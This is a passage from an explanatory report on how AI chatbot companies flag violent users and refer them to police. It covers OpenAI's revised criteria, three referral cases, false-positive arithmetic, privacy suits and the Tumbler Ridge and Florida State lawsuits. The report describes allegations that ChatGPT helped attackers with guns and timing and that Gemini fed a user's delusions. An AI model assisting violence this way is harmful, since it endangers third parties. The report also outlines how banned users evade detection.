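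The revised wording still includes "imminent", even though the attack came eight months after the ban. OpenAI must therefore be interpreting the word more broadly than most people would, or letting reviewers infer imminence from weaker signs. Either approach could catch someone who moves slowly towards violence, but outsiders can't tell from the wording what the new threshold is.

O'Leary said the work on the criteria took place "several months ago", probably after the ban but before the attack. If so, OpenAI may have had a rule under which it would have referred the shooter's old account to the police while the account was still in its records. She does not mention any search through accounts the company had banned for violence under the old rule. Such a search would have taken fairly little work, because reviewers had already read the conversations, and it might have led the company to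 report this account before the attack.

OpenAI also promised to have direct contacts with Canadian police and to check periodically how sensitive its automatic detection should be. OpenAI published the full procedure in April, and Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* noted that the company did so without mentioning Tumbler Ridge or any other attack.

Further changes, announced on 30 October, let the software act before a human reviewer does. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs. It will also be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Once the chat ends, ChatGPT can no longer reinforce the fixation or try to discourage it, and the user can presumably start another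 chat until the account is paused.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, since July, OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Unlike an alert about distress, this one warns parents that other people may be in danger. Only families who have linked their accounts receive it.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. It also did not publish how many accounts it had banned for violence. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the new criteria led to more referrals, or how many of the users were dangerous.

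OpenAI publishes much more about the requests it receives from governments. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for account information without conversation content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The figures for the previous six months were 224, 75 and 10, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of those ten emergency requests. These figures cover requests made by officials, not referrals, which the company initiates.

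The same page lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation sent to the American clearinghouse for such cases in six months. We should expect far fewer referrals for violence, because software can often match an illegal image to a known copy, while a violent sentence may be fiction. But the figure shows that the company can publish regular counts of sensitive reports without naming anyone.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and new figures every six months after that. It has not committed to publishing particular figures. The most useful would be the share of referrals in which police found a real danger, because the total number of referrals could rise through better detection or more mistakes.

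### What happened after three referrals

The best-documented referral concerns a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. After his girlfriend left him in March 2026, he told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month, and described a place and a weapon. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, reviewers read them and the company reported them to the FBI, which passed them to the county sheriff about six days before his arrest, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Palm Beach Post.

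The police checked on the woman and learned that he had been harassing her from a series of new phone numbers. She had kept screenshots. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), relaying USA Today, reports that in August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. The court gave him eight years' probation without a formal conviction.

Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. Even if the lawyer was right, the referral was useful because it led police to a woman who was already the victim of a crime. But it may have been slow, since the article dates his threats to March and police arrested him in May. His own deadline may have passed by then.

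In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly told ChatGPT, in conversations over two months, that he meant to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo reports that the farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

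The Florida file also lacked the chatbot's replies. These can matter to both sides because they may show that the user was inventing a story, or that the chatbot encouraged him. A company might leave them out to disclose as little as possible, but it also has an interest in what investigators learn about its product. When a referral leads to an arrest, the police and the defence should both get the complete exchange.

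The third case involves Anthropic. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), an arrest report says that Claude's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a Florida sheriff's office and that a human then reviewed them. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) says the user, a woman who reportedly used Claude like a diary, now faces a second-degree felony charge. Anthropic has not confirmed the case. If she wrote the words only to Claude, a court may have to decide how far a private outburst shows what someone intends to do.

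None of the three is a clear example of the police visiting the wrong person. But such mistakes would rarely become public, because no charge or trial follows when police visit, for example, a novelist who poses no threat. We can therefore learn little from the known cases about how often referrals go wrong.

### What other companies disclose

The companies are hard to compare because they disclose different things. Meta's count of more than 800 contacts with law enforcement in 2025 is not specific to its chatbot. The arrest report suggests that Anthropic's process is much like OpenAI's, with an automatic flag followed by human review and then a referral to police, but one unconfirmed case is not enough to establish what threshold the company uses.

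*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. This does not show that anyone reads a chat because it seems dangerous, and the Gavalas family alleges that nobody intervened after 38 flags. Character.AI reportedly responded to the CCDH test by discussing disclaimers and fiction, which leaves unclear what the company does when a user threatens a real person.

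### Why most flags are wrong

Attackers are so rare that even an excellent detector will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose that one in a million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 1,200 people, is planning an attack. Suppose also that a classifier catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, which are generous assumptions about its accuracy.

The classifier would flag about 1,190 people who were planning attacks. It would also wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the other 1.2 billion users, or 1.2 million people. Only about one flagged user in a thousand would be planning an attack.

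Now suppose that human reviewers keep 95 percent of the true flags and only 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves about 1,130 planners among 13,100 people, or roughly one in twelve. The same result comes from multiplying the starting odds by the improvement at each stage:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (0.99 ÷ 0.001) × (0.95 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.094

The classifier multiplies the odds by 990 and the reviewers multiply them by another 95, but the starting odds are so low that the final odds are only about 1 to 11.

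Reviewing 1.2 million flagged users for five minutes each would also take 100,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 2,500 people.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of users who are planning an attack, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that share. If it were one in 100,000, nearly half of the people left after review would be dangerous, compared with fewer than one in a hundred if it were one in ten million.

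The example probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy as well. It assumes their judgments are independent of the classifier's, but they read much the same text that misled the classifier, and a convincing murder scene may fool both. False positives would also be more common among crime writers, people with frightening intrusive thoughts and people who exaggerate when angry.

### Moving the threshold

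A company can adjust the classifier, the reviewers' standard or both. The table keeps the same 1,200 planners and varies one stage at a time. The rates are again invented, but they follow the usual pattern in which catching a larger share of dangerous users also means flagging a larger share of harmless ones.

| Setting | Classifier catches / wrongly flags | Reviewers keep, true / false | Planners referred | Harmless users referred | Planners' share |
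|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 99% / 0.1% | 95% / 1% | 1,129 | 12,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Looser classifier | 99.9% / 1% | 95% / 1% | 1,139 | 120,000 | 1 in 106 |
| Stricter classifier | 80% / 0.01% | 95% / 1% | 912 | 1,200 | 1 in 2.3 |
| Looser review | 99% / 0.1% | 99% / 5% | 1,176 | 60,000 | 1 in 52 |
| Stricter review | 99% / 0.1% | 60% / 0.1% | 713 | 1,200 | 1 in 2.7 |

Moving from the stricter review to the starting example adds 416 planners and 10,800 harmless users to those reported, or about 26 harmless users for each extra planner. Loosening the review again adds about 1,000 harmless users for each extra planner, and using the looser classifier adds around 10,500. So lowering a very strict threshold can be worthwhile even when lowering a moderate one is not.

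OpenAI actually makes far fewer referrals than any row shows, about 200 a quarter, or 15 a week. The starting example would produce 13,100 in a quarter, about 65 times as many, even if the same users turned up every week and OpenAI reported each only once. Either far fewer than one user in a million is planning an attack, or OpenAI refers only a small share of those who are. If the one-in-a-million guess were right, 200 referrals would cover about a sixth of the users planning attacks, even if every referral were correct and named a different person.

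### When the police should hear

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police can find out things a chatbot company can't. They may learn about an earlier assault, a gun in the house or a complaint from a former partner, as they soon did in Florida. A visit may take an hour, which is a small loss compared with the irreversible harm of a missed attack.

Base rates are also a weaker excuse for not telling the police once people have carefully reviewed an account. According to The Next Web, about a dozen employees had looked at the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, so the company was no longer relying on an automated flag alone. When several people who have read the conversations recommend a referral, their judgement should count for much more than a classifier's score.

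Twelve thousand mistaken referrals a week would expose more than 600,000 people a year to police attention, if each person were referred only once. Many would face an awkward conversation, but some could be searched, lose their jobs or have a frightening encounter with armed officers. In a country where the police abuse their powers, a referral might put the user in more danger than anyone he had written about. OpenAI's international cases can pass through the FBI and a foreign ministry, and each office may make a warning seem more urgent without adding evidence.

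The referrals would also create work for the police. If each of 13,100 referrals took two officers two hours, the work would fill the weekly hours of about 1,300 full-time officers, which is manageable when spread across the world. The looser classifier would require about 12,000 officers, and officers who found nothing a hundred times in a row might stop taking the warnings seriously.

Fear of the police may also silence people who would otherwise ask for help. 虎嗅网 warns that users may censor themselves and so hide the risks that monitoring is meant to find. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. At 1.2 billion users, the same share would be 1.8 million people. If fear of a police visit stopped 1 percent of them from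 talking, that would be 18,000 people, fifteen times the number of people planning violence in the example.

According to CADE, OpenAI did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, so much of users' fear of being reported for mentioning suicide would be mistaken. But a frightened user may not know the rule and may stay silent. It is uncertain how much harm that silence would do, since some people get useful support from a chatbot and others get worse. The company could reduce the harm by telling users, as soon as they mention suicide, when it would and would not contact anyone.

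Tech Policy Lab reports that Sam Altman has compared conversations with a chatbot to those with a therapist, which the law keeps confidential. Therapists sometimes have to break that confidence to protect someone, but they have met the patient and can ask more questions first, whereas a chatbot company's reviewer usually has only text from a stranger. Therapists are also accountable to their profession and the courts. American law lets companies disclose messages in an emergency but, 虎嗅网 notes, doesn't set a detailed standard for when they should.

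Each response should have its own threshold, based on how much harm a mistake would do. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a user is planning violence is enough for a chatbot to answer more cautiously or for a person to read the conversation. A one-in-twelve chance may justify asking the police to check their records and, if those add to the concern, visit the user, but it can't justify an arrest. On this reasoning, OpenAI was right to loosen a rule that had blocked a referral after so much human review, but it should be very reluctant to make the automatic stage more sensitive just to catch the few planners it still misses.

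### The lawsuit over outside reviewers

Every step from flagging a conversation to referring a user to the police depends on people reading chats that users may have thought were private. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that in September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

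That month, the news site 404 Media had reported on Project Lily, in which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies. Their job is apparently to improve the chatbot rather than to look for attackers. Constantin reports that they don't see usernames but can see a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about a user, which sometimes indicates where the person lives.

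OpenAI says that a program removes personal information first, but its description of the program warns that it can miss some. The company was asked where it told users that people might read their chats, and after the article appeared it pointed to a help page. In a different privacy lawsuit, OpenAI argued in August that the plaintiff had accepted terms telling users that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

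That argument may succeed in court, but few people who accept a privacy policy expect a contractor to read what they write about their marriage. Constantin adds that, under a 2025 ruling by Europe's highest court, a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual reader could not identify them.

Reviewing flagged threats and rating ordinary replies need different justifications. Reviewing a threat may protect someone's life, and it can't depend on the user's permission because an attacker would refuse. Rating ordinary replies improves a product and could easily be optional. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review for this purpose only when users have switched on a setting that allows it, and that it removes account identifiers first. If OpenAI did the same, it could read far fewer private conversations without weakening its search for attackers.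 Mixing the two also makes safety monitoring harder to defend, since people who learn that contractors grade their chats may come to distrust all monitoring.

### Why a ban doesn't keep someone out

A dangerous user whose account is banned can usually get a new email address in minutes and open another account. To recognise him, the company has to link the new account to the old one through something he reuses, such as a phone number, payment card, device or internet connection. A careful user can change most of these, and some can point to the wrong person, because a family may share a laptop and a university may share a network.

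O'Leary acknowledged that OpenAI already had a system for finding people who return after a ban for violence when it missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. She promised to prioritize the most dangerous users. This is sensible because a false match matters less when the old account contained detailed threats and the only consequence is that a person checks the new one.

Checking everyone's identity at registration would make it much harder for banned users to return. It would also end anonymous use for more than a billion people, including women hiding from violent partners, to keep out a very small number. A narrower option is to require proof of identity only when a new account partly matches one banned for violence. OpenAI already has some of what this would need, since it uses an outside company, Persona, to let adults correct a mistaken estimate of their age.

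A banned user who returns with a new name and phone may still be recognisable if their chats repeat the same grievance, target and turns of phrase. To look for this, the company would have to keep some record of what banned users wrote and compare it with other people's chats, which is a serious intrusion. Checking only new accounts that a classifier has already flagged would reduce the intrusion considerably.

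Even if one company detected every dangerous user, those users could switch to another company's chatbot. Developers could share identifiers of users they had banned for credible threats, much as hash-matching lets them recognise known files. But one company's mistake could then shut a harmless person out of every major chatbot, so a shared list would need a high standard for entry, an expiry date for each entry and an appeal process that all the companies honoured. The list would not stop people from running open-weight models on their own computers.

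A ban may sometimes be the wrong first step, because it alerts the user that someone has noticed him and encourages him to return where nobody knows his history. A temporary suspension gives him a reason to come back to the same account, where software or a reviewer can assess his new messages alongside his earlier ones. The company could also leave the account open with much stricter replies while it decides whether to call the police, provided it is confident that the restrictions work. In the gravest cases, it is safer to refer the user to the police before closing his account, so that somebody outside the company is already looking for him when the company can no longer see his activity.

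## What the courts are being asked to decide

When OpenAI reports a user to the police, it acts under its own policy. Families who have sued the company argue that the law already required it to make a report, or at least to provide a chatbot that would not help an attacker. To win damages for negligence, they must show that the company owed the victims a duty of care, broke it and so caused the harm. They must also overcome any rule that shields the company, such as the constitutional protection of free speech.

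The cases are still at an early stage. A company that asks for dismissal now argues that it would not be liable even if the plaintiffs' account were true, so the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only the law. If the judge lets a suit proceed, the two sides exchange evidence, and a jury usually decides what was reasonable and what caused the deaths. The judge decides whether a duty exists, which is why the two sides have argued mostly about duty so far.

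### Tarasoff v. Regents

American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. If a train passenger overhears a murder plot and tells nobody, the victim's family can't sue the passenger. The best-known exception comes from the California Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*.

In 1969 an outpatient at a University of California hospital told his psychologist he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police briefly detained the patient, then let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior ordered no further steps to confine the patient. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents,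 and the patient killed her soon after she returned. The court took these facts from her parents' complaint because the university, like OpenAI now, had asked for dismissal before any trial.

The court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care "to protect the intended victim against such danger". Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The judges accepted that patients need confidentiality but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

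The court let the suit go ahead because nobody had warned the victim, even though the psychologist had called the police. Under the same rule, a chatbot company might have to do more than report a threat to the police. But the court dismissed the claim that the campus police should have warned the victim. Although they had questioned the patient and knew about the threat, they had no special relationship with him or with her. This part of the decision helps OpenAI because knowing about a danger was not enough to create a duty.

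Other states have followed California to different degrees. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit them to disclose a threat, and four that recognise no duty. In 1985 California passed a statute limiting the duty to serious threats that the patient has communicated against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. In 1999 the Texas Supreme Court declined to create a duty to warn in a case where a patient had told his psychiatrist that he wanted to kill his stepfather and later did so. A Florida appeals court also refused in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because psychiatrists predict violence poorly. A Florida judge hearing the Florida State University suits may therefore hesitate to ask more of a software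 company than of a psychiatrist.

### Comparing a chatbot company with a therapist

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, wants courts to extend a narrow version of the duty to AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the TechCrunch report, OpenAI rejects the comparison in the Tumbler Ridge cases with a psychotherapist who hears a patient seriously threaten an identifiable person.

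California courts first ask whether the defendant had a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. If so, they consider whether policy reasons, such as the burden on the defendant, should limit the duty. A therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, meets him repeatedly and can sometimes start the process of confining him. OpenAI accepts almost anyone who signs up and controls little except the account, but it has a complete transcript, which no therapist has, and can end the service at once. The case for a special relationship seems weak for an ordinary customer and considerably stronger after staff have read a customer's conversations, discussed whether she is dangerous and banned her.

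Courts have been reluctant to find such relationships online. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a social website owed no duty to a user who died after buying drugs from someone he had met there. The court reasoned that the site's features treated all content alike. That reasoning protects OpenAI less than it would protect a message board, because a chatbot writes each reply to fit what the user has said.

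The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty may be the requirement of an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had threatened to kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed one. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, the boy's mother or local parents, because he had not threatened anyone in particular. OpenAI says that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages never mentioned the school or any plaintiff. The families can answer that the police didn't need a victim's name to visit the shooter, but they didn't need one to visit the boy in *Thompson* either.

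Some courts are less strict. Also in 1980, a federal court applying Nebraska law in *Lipari v. Sears, Roebuck* required only that a hospital could have foreseen danger to a class of people, after one of its patients fired into a crowded nightclub. Lior notes that courts are divided over whether foreseeability is enough or a closer link to the victim is needed. The broader test would cover far more chatbot conversations, but it suits mass shootings better because an attacker who wants to kill strangers may not know whom he will hit.

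Lior's own first worry is whether a company's moderators could predict violence, since even trained therapists find it hard to show that they can. Psychiatrists raised the same objection in *Tarasoff*. The court replied that therapists had to use only the ordinary skill of their profession, and that the therapists in that case had in fact predicted the killing. Tumbler Ridge may be similar, because some of OpenAI's staff allegedly saw the danger and recommended a referral. But reviewers of chatbot conversations do not belong to an established profession whose standards a court could apply, so a judge would have to look to the company's written criteria, the practice of its competitors or expert witnesses.

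Lior argues that weak privacy protection online makes a duty to disclose easier to justify, because a therapist who warns a victim breaks a promise of confidentiality to the patient, while a technology company has usually promised its users much less. National Law Review describes a ruling that fits this view. In a dispute over whether OpenAI had to produce users' chats as evidence, Judge Stein distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phone calls were wiretapped, because the users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company.

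One weakness of this argument is that many people tell a chatbot things they would tell a therapist because they think nobody will find out. Justice William Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, feared that people who needed treatment would avoid it or not speak openly, and that violence might rise as a result. He also expected therapists to protect themselves by confining harmless patients. A chatbot company with a billion users could cause both problems on a much larger scale. Lior recognises this danger, and adds that a broad duty might encourage companies to watch users closely and give governments access to the data they collect.

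She would therefore start with conversations that automated systems have already flagged. She calls the Tumbler Ridge facts relatively straightforward, because classifiers flagged the content and people reviewed it. A company could be tempted to stop looking if its duty depended on what it knew, but she expects courts to reject willful blindness. Her proposal would cover the June 2025 decision about the shooter's first account. It would do little about the second account unless that one was also flagged, and it would not help victims of a user whom the company's software missed.

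### Suing over the replies

*Tarasoff* concerns someone who fails to stop another person's violence. A company whose own conduct creates a danger owes ordinary care to the people it may foreseeably hurt, even if it has no special relationship with anyone, just as a driver owes care to pedestrians he has never met. The plaintiffs therefore have good reason to emphasise what ChatGPT wrote as well as OpenAI's silence. For third parties, the argument based on what ChatGPT wrote is probably more promising, because it doesn't depend on treating a software company as a therapist.

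A plaintiff who claims defective design can avoid some of the argument about what the company knew. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for an unsafe product even if it was careful. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended this protection to bystanders, reasoning that they need it more than buyers do because they have no chance to inspect the product. A third party harmed by a chatbot user usually has no such chance either.

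The companies can answer that a conversation isn't a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom pickers became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the ideas in a book. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a Florida federal judge treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned faults in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas in its conversations. The lack of an alert when a user describes an attack looks like a design fault. A sentence praising a user's plan is harder to classify, since a plaintiff could call it either a dangerous idea or the output of a badly designed app.

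A claim that the company failed to warn users is weaker when a user harms a stranger, because a notice that ChatGPT can encourage violence would do little to deter someone who wants encouragement. The claim makes more sense in the suit against Google, where a clear warning about delusions might have influenced Jonathan Gavalas while he still doubted Gemini's responses.

News4JAX (2026) lists among the claims in one of the Florida State suits negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person one knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it, such as handing car keys to someone who is drunk. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the accused was planning. The theory seems to fit Tumbler Ridge better, because OpenAI had already judged that user unfit to have an account, though the families would still need to show that it should have recognised her when she came back.

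The Tumbler Ridge victims and families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, a claim that requires proof of more than carelessness. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against social media companies over an Islamic State attack. The court required conscious, culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had offered the same service to everyone. By contrast, in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a murder manual that a hired killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book.

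Unlike the manual, ChatGPT allegedly gave the Tumbler Ridge shooter help specific to her. But OpenAI plainly did not intend to help murderers, and it says it discovered her second account only after the attack. The plaintiffs may have to argue that what a model "recognises" in a conversation counts as the company's knowledge. If a bank clerk learns that a customer is laundering money, the law often treats the bank as knowing it. Extending that rule from employees to software would be a large step.

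### Breach and causation

If there was a duty, a jury would have to decide whether the company behaved reasonably. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose one in twelve users who remain under suspicion after review is planning an attack, as in the earlier example, and the police would stop one such attack in five. Sixty referrals would prevent one attack, and 55 of the 60 would concern harmless people. Many jurors would accept 55 unnecessary police visits to prevent a school shooting. They might feel differently if a few of the visits ended badly, or if only one in a thousand of these users were planning an attack.

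In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the best evidence of breach is the alleged recommendation by OpenAI's investigators, because it was made before the shooting. OpenAI can answer that a reasonable company may set a high threshold for reporting customers, and that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times. OpenAI's rule changes after the shooting may count for less than the public expects, because American federal courts do not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence. If they did, companies might be afraid to make such improvements.

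According to Claims Journal (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI treated deaths, if it considered them at all, as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand". OpenAI denies that it was protecting its image. The plaintiffs don't need to prove motive to show negligence, which depends only on whether the decision was reasonable, but motive could support punitive damages.

The jury must assess causation differently for each claim. If the claim is that OpenAI should have told the police, the jury must consider what they would have done with a report in June 2025 and whether that would still have mattered eight months later. For a claim about the chatbot's replies, it must consider what the same user would have done if the replies had been better. CyberScoop reports that in the Florida State case, the family of one of the men killed alleges a "direct causal connection" between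 the company's breach and the shooting.

Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT explained how to operate a gun just before the attack, but also that this gun failed to fire and the attacker went back to his car for the one he used. The last-minute advice may therefore have contributed little to the deaths. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT had helped earlier with the second gun, and with timing, so the family's case doesn't depend on the advice about the gun that failed.

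OpenAI has already disputed causation in the case of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI said that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. The company could make a similar argument about an attacker with a long history of violent interests. But a harm can have several causes, and a defendant whose conduct was a substantial factor can be liable alongside others.

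The most intuitive defence is that someone else loaded the gun, went to the school and fired. Courts have often held that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but they make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the key to a house can't avoid liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar. If a court finds that a chatbot company had a duty to guard against users' violence, it will struggle to hold that such violence excuses the company. The defence is therefore strongest when the attack was hard to foresee, so the argument again depends on what the company knew.

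### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why a social network usually isn't liable for a user's defamatory post. But when a user asks a chatbot a question, the company's own model writes the answer.

Joshi, whose husband died at Florida State, expects OpenAI to raise this defence. She argues that ChatGPT communicates actively with its users and doesn't merely store what others have written, and that OpenAI is responsible for creating and developing the information it uses for training. Her first argument is better because the advice to a particular user did not exist until the model wrote it, whereas much of the training text came from other people, and Section 230 normally protects that kind of material. The law also denies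 protection to anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the content.

Section 230 may help OpenAI even less against the claim that it should have called the police. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California let a woman sue a networking website that allegedly knew two men were using it to find rape victims and failed to warn her. Her claim concerned what the company knew and did not disclose, so it did not treat the site as a publisher. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can describe their main claim the same way. Press accounts of OpenAI's motions mention arguments about free speech, the lack of a duty and the company's lack of foresight, but not Section 230.

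How the First Amendment applies is a more open question. It protects speech from the government, and it can also limit damages, because a court order to pay for one's words may deter speech as effectively as a regulation. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which the American free-speech group FIRE submitted in the Character.AI case, makes this point. A model's output may express its developer's choices, and users have their own right to receive information. A rule that punished every dangerous answer could also make chatbots useless to historians and crime writers.

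In May 2025 the judge in that case rejected Character.AI's claim to First Amendment protection "at least for now" and let the suit proceed (AP News, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, 2025). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Her order is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it.

Even if a chatbot's replies are speech, the First Amendment does not protect all speech. *Rice v. Paladin* shows that instructions for a crime can lose protection, though that case was unusually easy because the publisher admitted its intent. Encouragement gets more protection. To punish someone for urging violence, the government generally has to show that the words were intended to produce imminent lawless action and were likely to do so. The intent requirement is awkward to apply to a language model. OpenAI's failure to call the police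 raises an easier First Amendment question, because a duty to call them would not restrict anything ChatGPT could write.

### Tumbler Ridge

Seven families sued OpenAI in a California federal court on 29 April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous and that the company decided not to warn the police (Field, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs sued at the start of September, bringing the total to 37 claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the new suits were filed because OpenAI walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

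The province then sued. Like the families, it alleges that the company's leaders rejected a recommendation to tell the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for a referral.

OpenAI first asked for the lawsuits to be heard in Canada. In dozens of motions filed in September, it argued that British Columbia's courts were best placed to judge a case about the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun laws, and that the witnesses and records were there. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's view that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating local companies. Under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*, American judges can dismiss a case they have the power to hear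 if a court elsewhere is better suited to it.

The argument about witnesses is reasonable for testimony about the shooter's life. But the people who decided not to call the police probably worked in California, and so did many of those who designed ChatGPT. The province's decision to sue in California also weakens OpenAI's argument about the province's interests.

The choice of court could affect the result. Canada caps damages for pain and suffering far below what some American juries award, and British Columbia's Apology Act would prevent the families from using Altman's published apology as evidence of fault. However, Canadian law leaves some room for disclosing confidential information. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group could override even lawyer-client confidentiality. That decision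 permits disclosure without requiring it, and OpenAI would no doubt emphasize that the danger must be imminent.

In December, OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. There is no reported ruling on that request or on the earlier motions. If the judge sends the cases to Canada, an American court may never decide whether OpenAI had any legal duty to these victims.

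### The order on the chat logs

The main ruling so far concerns public access to the shooter's conversations, which the plaintiffs had included in their amended complaints and in their briefs against moving the cases to Canada. OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to seal the conversations, and on 3 December 2026 she refused to do so wholesale.

American courts presume that the public can see their records, so a party that wants secrecy must give specific and compelling reasons. The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI cited the continuing police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. Corley noted that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She called the company's reference to provincial privacy law vague. Nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the month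 or more that the motions were pending.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that carry or store people's electronic messages may disclose them. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT or that, if it does, OpenAI could not consent to disclosure. The Act lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its release, and someone who writes to ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's own product, whereas an email provider carries messages between its customers.

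She did not hold that the Act can never apply to a chatbot, and another company could present better evidence. Whether the Act applies also matters outside these cases. If it does, a company that reports a user without being asked may need to rely on the exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI could then argue that a low threshold for referrals would be legally risky. If the Act doesn't apply, OpenAI can't make that argument, but users also lose a protection that many probably assumed they had.

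Corley allowed the plaintiffs to black out operational guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and references to living people outside the case. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor are a central issue. This seems a sensible balance, since the public can judge how the chatbot behaved without learning how to make weapons.

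The complaints and most of the briefs were due on the public docket on 8 December, but the complete logs were not included. Corley told the two sides to discuss the logs within seven days and file a combined sealing request within 14. Until the full conversations are public, outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim that the plaintiffs quote selectively.

### Florida State

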